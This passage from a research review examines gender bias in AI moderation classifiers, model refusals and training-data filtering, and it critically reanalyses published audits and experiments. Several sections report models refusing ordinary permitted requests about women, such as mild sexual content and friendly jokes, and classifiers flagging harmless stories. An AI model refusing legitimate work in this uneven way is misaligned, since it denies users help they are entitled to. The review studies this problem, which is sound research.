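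The results for individual datasets support this explanation. With OpenAI's flags, no group had a ratio above 1.64 on the film plots or above 4.22 on OpenAI's own dataset. Those two sources supply 714 of the 784 texts about men, yet the combined ratio for men is 5.05. A combined ratio can exceed the ratios for both main sources only if the group's texts are concentrated in the source with more errors. Anthropic's results show the same pattern, with maximums of 2.06 and 2.57 and a combined ratio for men of 2.96. Proebsting and colleagues do not report separate figures for women and men in each source, so it is unknown whether any difference would remain in a fair comparison.

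The way texts were tagged by gender also makes it harder to compare results for men and women. The word search for OpenAI's dataset used a list of slang for men that includes "dick" and "motherfucker", so a sexual or abusive passage can be tagged as text about men without describing a man. The list for women includes "bitch" and "slut", with the same effect. For films, the tag for men came partly from Wikipedia's lists of films about kings, princes, brothers and fathers, whereas the tag for women came from the list of films with conversations between women. Stories about kings tend to include killing, and of the 50 false positives sampled from OpenAI's service in the film collection, 29 involved violence and 25 involved sexual content.

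The services also flagged descriptions of violence against women. Claude blocked one-line synopses about a rape investigation and the murder of a call girl, both from programmes rated suitable for teenagers. Other high scores are hard to explain, such as the one Perspective gave to an episode in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents.

Stories are closer than forum comments to what people ask a chatbot to write. This audit gives no good evidence that services wrongly flag stories about women more often than stories about men. It does show that the services can block ordinary plots about violence, including those in which women are the victims.

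### When only the word changes

The conventional texts included templates from Dixon and colleagues, who had inserted different groups into the same phrases, such as "hug male". OpenAI's service wrongly flagged none of these phrases for women or men. The ratios for Llama Guard were 0.15 for women and 0.16 for men. For Anthropic's Claude they were 1.56 and 1.91, so it made more mistakes on phrases about men. Perspective and Google also treated the two sexes similarly. OpenAI had trained its classifier on templates of this kind, so its perfect result is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary sentences, but that training does not explain the other services' results.

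Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, ran a larger swap test as part of an audit that involved five million queries between March and August 2024. They tested Perspective and the services of OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They replaced "woman" with "man", "women" with "men" and "female" with "male" in 1,514 template sentences and 2,294 posts from HateXplain, a dataset of short online posts. Words for women tended to get slightly higher scores, but the difference was much smaller than for sexual orientation, where sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". One example showed the opposite gender difference, with "Being female is fun" scoring 0.16 and "Being male is fun" scoring 0.18 when averaged over the services.

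Hartmann and colleagues also looked for the words behind the errors using SHAP, which hides different combinations of words in a text to estimate how much each word contributes to the score. "Breast" was among the five strongest contributors to Microsoft's false positives on one dataset, and "slut" and "raped" were among the top five for Google on another. The lists do not show how many texts each word affected, but they suggest a disparity that swap tests cannot detect. A sentence about breast cancer or rape is more likely to concern a woman than a man, and changing its pronouns would probably not change its score much.

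The same analysis found that many false positives were statements that described or opposed hatred. Two of the researchers read a sample of the errors and classed 6–9% of each service's false positives as counter-speech, which is text that criticises someone else's hateful statement. An essay that quotes a misogynist to rebut him, for example, could be wrongly flagged. These figures cover all eight groups in the audit, with no separate figure for women.

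### Insults to women and insults to men

A moderation service can be strict about harmless mentions of women, insults to women, both or neither. The researcher David Rozado tested how OpenAI's moderation service, as it stood in January 2023, handled insults. He wrote the report, *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that promotes economic choice and individual responsibility. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, which he repeated for each of 78 groups.

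The service was much more likely to label a negative comment as hateful when it was about women than when the same comment was about men. Gender accounted for 7.8% of the variation in the scores for these two groups. Among all groups ranked by average score, women came 21st and men 51st. Disabled people were at the top, and Republicans and wealthy people were at the bottom. Rozado argues that the service mostly protected groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged, and that treating people differently because of their sex is usually "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies".

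The experiment is a fair test of consistency because only the group changes. Someone who defines representational harm by social hierarchy could defend the inconsistency, but writing it into the rule would be more honest than leaving it to a classifier.

Rozado's result also differs from the over-flagging that Proebsting and colleagues measured, because a filter that blocks more insults to women directly reduces the misogyny users see. There is some evidence against a single cause for both results, in which the word "women" raises the score of any sentence, hostile or not. That should produce a large gap for harmless sentences too, but a year later Hartmann and colleagues found only small differences for gender, and OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five across all groups. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two tests used different sentences and perhaps different versions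 of the service.

A later audit covers more systems but cannot show whether the gap Rozado found has persisted. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) sent about 1.3 million template sentences to seven systems: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sentences mention 125 groups, including women, men and three slurs for women. Most combine "all" or "some" with a group and a hostile phrase, such as "are animals", and many add a call to act against the group.

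The moderation systems gave hostile sentences about gender an average score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the average for race (0.79) and well above that for education (0.56). They also agreed with each other more about gender than about most other subjects. Their strictness varied widely. Across all hostile sentences, Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave 0.51. The gender category combines women, men, transgender people and six slurs, and Fasching and Lelkes give no separate averages for women and men in their text.

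The results for harmless sentences are more reassuring. Most systems gave positive statements without slurs, such as "All women are great people", average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1. These averages cover all the groups, including white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, for whom Mistral's scores on positive sentences exceeded 0.99, so the average for women alone could be lower.

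The scores for hostile sentences do not show how much abuse the systems catch. OpenAI's service appears to flag a text at 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scores 0.5. The dataset would also count some true sentences as hate speech, such as "Some women are violent," and a low score for one of these is not clearly a mistake.

### Abuse that gets through

Hartmann and colleagues counted the hate speech that moderation services missed. They used datasets in which half of the texts were hateful, so the rates below do not depend on how common hate speech is online. One dataset, Civil Comments, contains forum comments, and most of its hateful texts are openly hostile. Another, ToxiGen, contains largely machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs or swearing.

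| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, Civil Comments | Harmless texts flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The reported figure of 33.2% for hateful ToxiGen texts missed by OpenAI's service is probably too low. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service classified 70.3% of ToxiGen texts correctly and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. For the other four services, the published error rates and accuracy are consistent.

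Google missed almost none of the openly hostile comments, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective rarely flagged harmless text but missed three quarters of the veiled prejudice. Part of that failure comes from its threshold for flagging text. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, so it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones.

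These figures combine all the groups. Neither this audit nor the one by Fasching and Lelkes gives a separate miss rate for abuse of women, so how much of it the services let through is unknown. The average rate may not apply to women, because the types of hostility differ. A remark such as "She'd be prettier if she let the men talk" contains no slur or threat, so a service that relies on those signals would probably let it through.

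Hartmann and colleagues compare groups by AUC and conclude that women "consistently received the most accurate moderation", but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that most of the services they tested separated hateful from harmless text about women at least as well as they did for other groups. For each group, they calculated the AUC on a set in which half the texts concerned the group and half came from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, women had the highest AUC of the eight groups for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Perspective. With OpenAI's service, women had the lowest AUC on ToxiGen, at 82%, and three other groups scored higher than women on Civil Comments. The ToxiGen results are also based on only 202 sentences about women.

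The word analysis gives one hint that moderation services can miss abuse of women. In the hateful posts that Google's service missed, "girls" and "feminine" were among the five words that lowered the score most. This finding rests on few texts, because Google missed only 4% of the hateful posts in that dataset. Still, it suggests that words for women do not always raise the score, and it agrees with what Wang and Song found for two general-purpose models.

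Machine-written abuse may be harder to detect. *HateBench* (2025) tested detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's service, on hate speech written by language models. It reports that they performed poorly on the output of newer models, which use a larger vocabulary. A chatbot's filter could therefore block a harmless scene about an assault and allow a fluent paragraph explaining why women should not lead.

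### How far the results apply now

The newest systems in these audits date from late 2024, and several have since changed or will soon shut down. Jigsaw is closing Perspective without helping users move to a replacement. It planned to handle access requests only until February 2026, so researchers who did not already have access can no longer expect to repeat the tests.

Hartmann and colleagues audited an older OpenAI text classifier. Its only tested successor is the "omni-moderation" model, which Fasching and Lelkes audited only for hate speech, leaving out the sexual and violent categories where frank writing about women is most at risk. Stranisci and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, but their sentences about women were not comparable to their sentences about men. Anthropic's entry in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues was a prompt rather than a fixed product, so its error rates depend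 on which Claude model is used.

Readers of a website usually cannot tell which of these results apply to it. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching says that Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use, but thinks it "highly likely" that they use these or similar systems, or are seriously considering them. Proebsting and colleagues have published their texts and code, so other researchers could run the same comparison on current services. A fair test of gender would need synopses about women and men that match in genre and level of violence.

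## When models refuse requests about women more often than requests about men

A request can go unanswered because a classifier blocked it or because the model itself refused. The fix for unequal treatment of women and men depends on which of these is the cause. A developer can adjust a classifier's threshold or retrain it without changing the language model. The model has no such threshold for its own refusals, so the developer has to train it further or change its instructions.

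It is hard to tell from outside whether the model or a filter stopped an answer. A detailed explanation of why a request is sexist probably comes from the model, and a fixed error message suggests a filter, but a short apology could come from either. Repeating the request may not settle it. Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks. After the service twice rejected one artist's request for a painting of Oedipus and the sphinx, she asked a third time in the same words. She guessed that the filter was checking the finished picture, which differs each time, rather than the request. Most studies of unequal refusal face the same uncertainty.

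### Matched requests about women and men

Balestri (2024), in *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, sent OpenAI's chatbot four pairs of requests, three sexual and one about killing. Each pair had one request about a man and one about a woman. In June 2024 Balestri made each request 30 times, in a new conversation each time, and counted how often the chatbot fulfilled it. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, sent the same requests to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental in January 2025. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

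| Request | ChatGPT-4o, man | ChatGPT-4o, woman | Gemini 2.0, man | Gemini 2.0, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, mild | 86.7% | 6.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Sexual, explicit | 33.3% | 20.0% | 93.3% | 23.3% |
| Sexual, intercourse | 23.3% | 0% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 80.0% | 0% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| Average | 55.8% | 6.7% | 68.3% | 33.3% |

ChatGPT-4o accepted 63.3% of the versions that mentioned neither sex, so mentioning a man changed the acceptance rate little on average, while mentioning a woman lowered it greatly. The model accepted male-specific requests 8.4 times as often as female-specific ones. Balestri writes that it accepted them 17.7 times more frequently, but that figure is the odds ratio.

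The model also never accepted a request about killing a white, Black, Asian or Native American person. It therefore treated women the same way as every racial group in the test, and men were the exception.

The average gap in acceptance between requests about men and requests about women was 35 percentage points with Gemini, down from 49 with ChatGPT-4o. Balestri stresses that the gap shrank because Gemini accepted more violence against women, which is true of the violent pair of requests. However, the mild sexual pair contributed more than twice as much to the change, and there Gemini accepted both more requests about women and fewer about men. On the explicit pair, the gap grew from 13 points to 70. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison does not show one developer correcting an earlier mistake.

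The 120 trials behind each average repeat only four requests per gender, so they are good evidence of how the models handled those requests but weak evidence of how they would handle others. Balestri alone decided what counted as an acceptance, and excluded three of Gemini's answers because they were partly in Vietnamese. Every request was also placed inside a block of standard text that ordinary users would be unlikely to write. The published wording of that text differs between the two studies, which could account for some of the difference between the models. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models.

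ChatGPT-4o showed no gender gap in its handling of image requests. When Balestri asked it to add a partly undressed man or woman to a picture, it produced neither within ten attempts.

### The reasons GPT-5 gave

*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* tested GPT-5 with the sentence openings from Wyer and Black's GPT-3 experiment, such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", sending each one 2,000 times. When GPT-5 received only the opening, with no instruction to complete it, it refused 11.52% of the prompts about women (1,152) and 0.59% of those about men (59).

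GPT-5 explained 967 of its refusals of requests about women, which suggests that the model, not a filter, made most of them. Of these explanations, 61.5% cited harm or safety, and 58.4% named gender discrimination as the harm to be avoided. GPT-5 explained only 29 refusals of requests about men, of which 27.6% cited harm or safety and 37.9% named gender discrimination.

The study calls GPT-5's explanations "a direct read" of how the model classifies harm, which is too strong because a model's stated reasons can be misleading. It also concludes that GPT-5 anticipated discrimination against women 33 times as often as against men. That ratio is 967 divided by 29, and those counts include explanations that never mention discrimination. The refusal rates differ by a smaller but still large factor of about 20.

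The overall refusal rates could reflect caution about misogyny or caution about women as a subject, depending on which openings GPT-5 refused. If all 1,152 refusals followed "Why are women so", the model refused 58% of the requests that most obviously invite an insult and none of the others, which would look like caution about misogyny. If the refusals were spread evenly across the openings, it also refused to finish "Women can" about 230 times, which would look like caution about women as a subject.

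### Moral judgments about harming women and men

A model may judge harm to women more strictly than other harm even when nobody asks it to write anything violent. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 50 times per question whether various acts would be acceptable if they prevented a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 gave harassing a woman a 1 every time, rating it less acceptable than harassing a man (3.34 on average) or sacrificing one person (3.61).

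Fulgu and Capraro suspected that post-training had made the model sensitive to topics in public debates about gender. To test this, they compared abuse, which is central to those debates, with torture, which is less central. GPT-4 rated abusing a woman 1 in every answer, while abusing a man averaged 4.2. Torturing a woman averaged 4.25, and the victim's sex made almost no difference, so the word "woman" alone did not produce the strict rating of 1.

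Because the answer never varies, it looks more like a reflex than a judgment about harassment and nuclear war. The bias did not appear when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations, which also suggests that it does not reflect a settled view that women matter more. But "abuse" and "harass" may suggest sexual violence more strongly when the victim is a woman, so the paired questions may not have been quite equivalent. The torture result is also hard to reconcile with Balestri's finding on killing, since neither act has a special link to women. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we cannot tell which difference matters.

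### Who tells the joke and who is its target

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, used a much larger set of requests. They wrote 80 requests for jokes, half of them friendly and half malicious, each with a speaker and a target. They then swapped the two. If $RR(A \to B)$ is the share of requests a model refuses when $A$ jokes about $B$, their measure is

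$$|RR(A \to B) - RR(B \to A)|.$$

Four of the five models refused jokes by men about women more often than jokes by women about men. The gap was 38.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-Reasoner, 32.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 25.0 for GPT-4o and 21.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Grok 4, which the researchers included as a less restricted model, the gap was 6.3 points and not statistically significant. GPT-4o classified all five models' answers, including its own, as refusals or non-refusals, but a human annotator agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 1,540 answers.

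The gap could arise because the speaker is a man or because the target is a woman. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues also made each request without naming a speaker. Adding a man as the speaker did not significantly change how often any model refused jokes about women, so most of the gap seems to come from the target's gender. Adding a woman as the speaker lowered refusals of jokes about women by 16 to 20 points in Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

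Another test kept the joke the same and changed only the speaker and listener. The models wrote the listener's reaction, which was colder when the speaker came from the more privileged group. These results combine sex with race and wealth, so they are weaker evidence about gender than the refusals.

### Rejected image requests

The artists in Taylor and colleagues' workshops made 2,092 requests to DALL-E 3, and its moderation system rejected 401 of them. Taylor and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict rejection from the individual words in a request. "Female" was among the 40 words most strongly associated with rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most strongly associated with acceptance. Some artists had noticed a similar pattern, and one said that putting women into any kind of scenery brought "so much more pushback".

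The regression had 2,088 words as predictors, almost one for every request, so the weight of any single word is unreliable. The list of words associated with rejection also includes "banana" and "robot", and the list for acceptance includes "snail". One artist made 713 of the requests, and the researchers kept repeated requests in the data, so repeated attempts at a single project could push a word up the list. The researchers say the analysis is not a comprehensive audit.

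If the artist with the sphinx guessed correctly, the problem may come from the image generator rather than the filter. Suppose DALL-E 3 tended to draw women with bare breasts when nobody had asked for them, and the filter rejected nudity in women and men equally. Requests for women would still fail more often, because the generator had sexualised them. The same could happen in text if a model wrote more sexual scenes about women and an even-handed filter checked its answers. In both cases the bias would be in the model that produced the content, so retraining the filter would not remove it.

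### Protection or exclusion

Developers have a reasonable case for making models stricter about some requests that concern women. Balestri cites research showing that deepfake pornography, which puts a real person's likeness into sexual material, disproportionately targets women. Developers cannot check why someone wants a text, so extra care may be sensible where most victims of a known form of abuse are women. Wrongly accepting a request may help someone humiliate a real woman, which is a greater harm than the few minutes an honest user may lose to a mistaken refusal.

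The argument that refusing more requests about women protects them depends on the kind of harm, and it cannot justify ChatGPT-4o's answers about killing. Most homicide victims worldwide are men, although most people killed by their partners are women. A model can protect women without accepting 80% of violent requests about men, and the obvious remedy is to refuse violent requests about both. Balestri similarly doubts that greater equality in Gemini is progress, because it was achieved by accepting more violence.

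The opposing argument is that frequent refusals treat women's bodies and lives as unsafe subjects. Kim and colleagues write that refusals can do representational harm by erasing a group when they are excessive, or by stereotyping a group as inherently vulnerable when they form a pattern. Balestri suggests that old expectations of female modesty influence moderation, but believes the main cause is companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Neither explanation comes with evidence from inside a company.

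A gap in refusal rates does not show which answers are wrong. If a model should always refuse the violent request and always answer the mild sexual one, whichever sex it names, then ChatGPT-4o was wrong on the killing request 80% of the time for men and never for women. On the mild sexual request, it was wrong 13% of the time for men and 93% for women. Gemini was wrong 93% of the time for men and 47% for women on the killing request, and 40% and 43% on the mild sexual one. By this standard, ChatGPT-4o properly protected women on the violent request but excluded them on the mild sexual one, a difference hidden by a single average for "female-specific requests". Gemini treated men and women almost equally on the mild sexual request but did worse than ChatGPT-4o for both on the violent one.

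Many societies regard women's bodies as more sexual than men's, so a developer could argue that the two mild requests are not equivalent. But a model that follows this convention also enforces it on users who reject it. It is also hard to see whom the refusal protects. In one example Balestri gives of an accepted sexual request about a man, the answer included advice on trust, discussing boundaries and emotional care afterwards.

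### An insult, a health question and a love scene

Protecting women is a good reason to refuse a request for a cruel joke about them, and the refusal does them very little harm. Kim and colleagues argue that a fair model would also refuse a malicious joke when the roles are reversed, and would write a friendly one in both directions. Half of their 80 requests were friendly, such as one for a light-hearted workshop joke about how the target solves problems, and the published gap combines these with the malicious requests. If the models refused many of the friendly jokes about women, they were avoiding women as a subject, not just contemptuous jokes about them.

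A question about how to check a breast for lumps is different, because refusing it protects nobody and could delay a diagnosis. If models refused such questions more often than questions about checking a testicle, they would simply be excluding women. None of these studies asked a model health questions, so they provide no refusal rate. ChatGPT-4o's answers to the mild sexual request give some reason for concern, though a medical question is much clearer evidence of a harmless purpose. A model can also leave out women's health without refusing anything, as *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* found in GPT-5's completions about breast cancer. A proper test would use many pairs of questions about comparable conditions in women and men, and count evasive answers as well as refusals.

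Whether a model should refuse to write a love scene depends largely on whether the characters are real people. The danger of deepfake-style abuse is a strong reason to refuse a scene about a real woman or man who has not consented. If both characters are invented adults, there is no victim to protect. Balestri's requests about intercourse come closest to this second case, and both models accepted fewer of them when they named a woman. However, those were requests for instructions, and the models might have accepted a novelist's request more often.

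When a model refuses to write a love scene about a woman, the refusal may reflect a general avoidance of sexual content. GPT-4 was also reluctant to write love scenes between men. In Taylor and colleagues' study, it declined an artist's request to make homoerotic poems more explicit, and he compared its earlier attempts to the work of "the most closeted poet I've ever read". To find out whether the woman's presence matters, a researcher would have to request the same scene with a man and a woman, two women, and two men, keeping the level of explicitness fixed.

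Taylor and colleagues propose letting adults opt in to less moderation, much as some search engines let users choose whether to see sensitive content. That would suit the novelist, but it would not be a good rule for scenes about real people, because the person in the scene is the one who needs to consent.

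## How filtering training data changes what a model can write about women

Refusals and blocks affect one request at a time, while filtering changes the text a model learns from. The argument that filtering leads to stereotyped writing about women has four premises: (1) filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men; (2) the removal changes the training data enough to matter; (3) a model trained on the remaining text handles text about women worse; and (4) a model that handles such text worse describes women in more stereotyped ways. There is good evidence for the first premise, but the studies usually cited for the fourth did not test it.

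### Which mentions of women filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight methods that developers use to keep harmful text out of training data. Some early developers relied on sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia. Later ones removed text that contained words from a list, text that a toxicity classifier scored too high, or text that differed too much from good writing. Developers have since become less open about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of one in the reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2, and only one short paragraph in the report on Google's Gemma.

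They therefore tested seven filters that outsiders can rebuild. They took five samples of English web pages from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 pages. They used software to find people's names and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and birthplace. The samples contained an average of 128,025 mentions each. The researchers divided the people into "Western" and "post-colonial", a group that includes minorities in Western countries such as African Americans, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

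| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Sexual word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hate word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
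| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter (web pages) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The Dolma classifier is a toxicity classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used to clean Dolma, its public collection of training text. The program profanity-check is another toxicity classifier. The two quality filters keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended.

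All five filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, but with Perspective there was almost no difference. It removed 0.11% of mentions of men and the same share of mentions of post-colonial women, and its slightly higher rate for Western women amounts to about four extra mentions out of 22,185. The researchers removed only sentences that Perspective scored at 0.8 or more, so a stricter threshold could give a different result.

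Some of the removed text is what a developer would want gone, so these removal rates are not error rates. Among the Western women whom the word lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five for Western women before filtering. Among the removed post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five. The removed men had much the same occupations as men in general, mainly acting, writing and politics. Much of the gap may therefore come from the kind of pages on which famous women appear, rather than from how a classifier has learned to score words for women.

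The word lists are crude. The words that most often triggered the sexual list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's first name, so if the list ignores capital letters, it may remove text about some men only because of their name. The phrase "married to" was among the most frequent triggers on the hate list, though it appears in many harmless biographies.

The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues found a large gap with the same sexual word list but almost none with three other filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the hate list had flagged 6.0% of those about women and 6.0% of those about men, and Dolma's classifier had flagged 25.5% and 23.5%. A filter that flags equal shares of these sentences can still remove a larger share of all sentences about women. For example, if the filters together flag 4% of all sentences about women and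 2% of those about men, a filter that catches 6% of the flagged sentences in each group removes 0.24% of all sentences about women and 0.12% of those about men.

The two annotators in that audit would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure and the one for safety classifiers come from the same unrepresentative sample. In one flagged passage, a writer recalls how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex.

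### How much the training data change

The sexual word list removes mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, but it barely changes women's share of all mentions. In an average sample, women account for 27,477 of 128,025 mentions (21.5%) before filtering and 26,386 of 124,728 (21.2%) after.

If $s$ is women's original share and a filter removes a fraction $r_w$ of the women and $r_m$ of the men, the new share is

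$$s' = \frac{s(1-r_w)}{s(1-r_w) + (1-s)(1-r_m)}.$$

The change in women's share after filtering depends on the ratio of the fraction of women kept to the fraction of men kept, which stays close to one when both removal rates are low. The word list keeps 96.0% of all women and 97.8% of all men. To reduce women's share to 20%, it would have to remove about 10.5% of the women while removing only 2.2% of the men.

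Quality filters have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. If a developer applied the filter based on recommended web pages and then the sexual word list, and the two worked independently, women's share would end at about 24.4%, higher than it began. Stranisci and Hardmeier caution that the quality filters are poor at finding harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia kept 90.5% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged, so the removal of harmful text does not explain why it removes men more heavily. A model still learns from the text that remains, regardless of why the rest was removed.

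Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make the under-representation of women worse. Their figures support this, but the conclusion would mislead if read as a claim that the effect is large. The web pages already mentioned nearly four famous men for every famous woman before filtering, and the filters hardly change that ratio.

Counting named people also misses most text about women. The count includes only people with a Wikidata entry, so it leaves out "my mother", "the patient" and "she", as well as a page about miscarriage that names nobody. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge this limitation and note that their sources cover more men than women. They also applied the word lists sentence by sentence, whereas some developers discard a whole page because of a single word. The loss of text about women could therefore be much larger or smaller than these counts suggest.

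*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google researchers built to train a model called T5. The Google researchers dropped entire pages if they contained any word from the sexual word list, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Because "sex" is on the list, the filter would also remove a page about sex discrimination at work.

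Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. This is the best evidence that a filter can remove serious writing on subjects that matter to women, although the researchers did not count pages about childbirth, rape or breast cancer.

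They also measured which identity words made removal more likely, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log\frac{P(w,\ \text{removed})}{P(w)\,P(\text{removed})}.$$

The PMI is zero if the list removes pages containing the word $w$ at the same rate as pages overall. If it removed 7% of all pages but 14% of those containing $w$, the PMI would be the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Words for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", had the highest values. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual, compared with 36% of those mentioning "gay". Some of that 22% discussed marriage or dating, but most of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" were the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

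Filters could plausibly remove much of the text on particular subjects, although the evidence does not support the claim that they greatly reduce women's share of the training data. Stranisci and colleagues argue that filtering out medical text would weaken a model's medical abilities, citing a 2026 paper by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford. This could harm women more, because a page about a gynaecological examination is more likely than a page about a broken wrist to contain a word from a list of sexual terms.

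### What a filtered model predicts badly

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) ran the most direct test of whether filtering harms a model's handling of text about women. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then three more on versions of C4 without the pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. The comparison model was also trained on filtered text, because C4 already excluded every page with a word from the sexual list.

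Only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so the strictest filter, set at 0.05, discarded 78% of the collection to remove a very small amount of clearly toxic text. At thresholds this low, a slight tendency to score harmless text about women higher can decide whether a page stays. Welbl and colleagues note that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias in Perspective concentrated on higher scores. The tie that Stranisci and Hardmeier found at 0.8 is therefore weak evidence about a filter set at 0.05.

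The filters made the models less toxic. In 25 texts generated without a prompt, the chance that at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity was 16% for the standard model and 4% for the model trained with the strictest filter. But the filtered model predicted ordinary text less well. Its loss per word-piece (a word or part of a word) rose by 0.17 on the least toxic pages and by 0.9 on the most toxic. Overall, it predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

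Welbl and colleagues measured the models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors. The standard model's loss was almost the same for both, at 3.414 for actresses and 3.412 for actors. After filtering, the loss rose for both but more for actresses. The researchers show the size of this gap only in a graph. The loss also rose more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans.

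This is decent evidence that filtering can make a model worse at predicting text about women. But it covers only one profession in one encyclopaedia, and a filter for sexual or rude language is especially likely to remove pages about actresses. The strictest filter also left a model with less than a quarter of the original pages, and having less text might by itself widen some gaps. The comparison didn't include a model trained on an equally small random selection of pages, which would have separated the effect of having less text from the effect of which text the filter removed.

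In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) obtained a related result with a different method. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic after it had been trained. One was to train it further on comments that people had labelled harmless. Another, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model while it writes.

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.41 corresponds to a perplexity of about 30, the same uncertainty as a choice among 30 equally likely word-pieces. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 (a loss increase of 0.74) on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and by 4.3 (a loss increase of 1.46) on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

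Xu and colleagues did not filter GPT-2's original training data, although their results are often grouped with Welbl's, and the survey by Wang and colleagues cites both as findings about removing toxic text from training data. Their list of 26 identity words includes "lesbian" and "latina" but no general word for women, such as "woman", "female" or "mother", so the fourfold increase does not measure how well the model handled text about women in general. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the same kind of imbalance in labelled comments that led early classifiers to flag harmless sentences about women.

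Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising hostility. Wang and colleagues report that, in a study by Longpre and colleagues, filtering reduced toxic output but also worsened the model's general performance and its ability to identify toxic text. Welbl and colleagues found a modest effect of the same kind. When they trained a toxicity classifier on each model's internal workings, its F1 score (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 for the standard model and 0.73 for the strictly filtered one. A model trained on little misogyny might fail to detect it in a user's draft, though neither study separately measured recognition of hostility towards women.

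### Why a small gap in loss can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues warn against reading too much into loss, and support the warning with a short proof. It concerns a filter that blocks a model's finished texts. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model writes a text $x$, and $c(x)$ the probability that the filter accepts it. Some biased filters accept certain texts very rarely, but assume that $c(x)$ is never lower than a small number $\varepsilon$. The model keeps writing new texts until the filter accepts one. The probability that $x$ is the text a user finally receives is

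$$p'(x) = \frac{c(x)\,p(x)}{Z},$$

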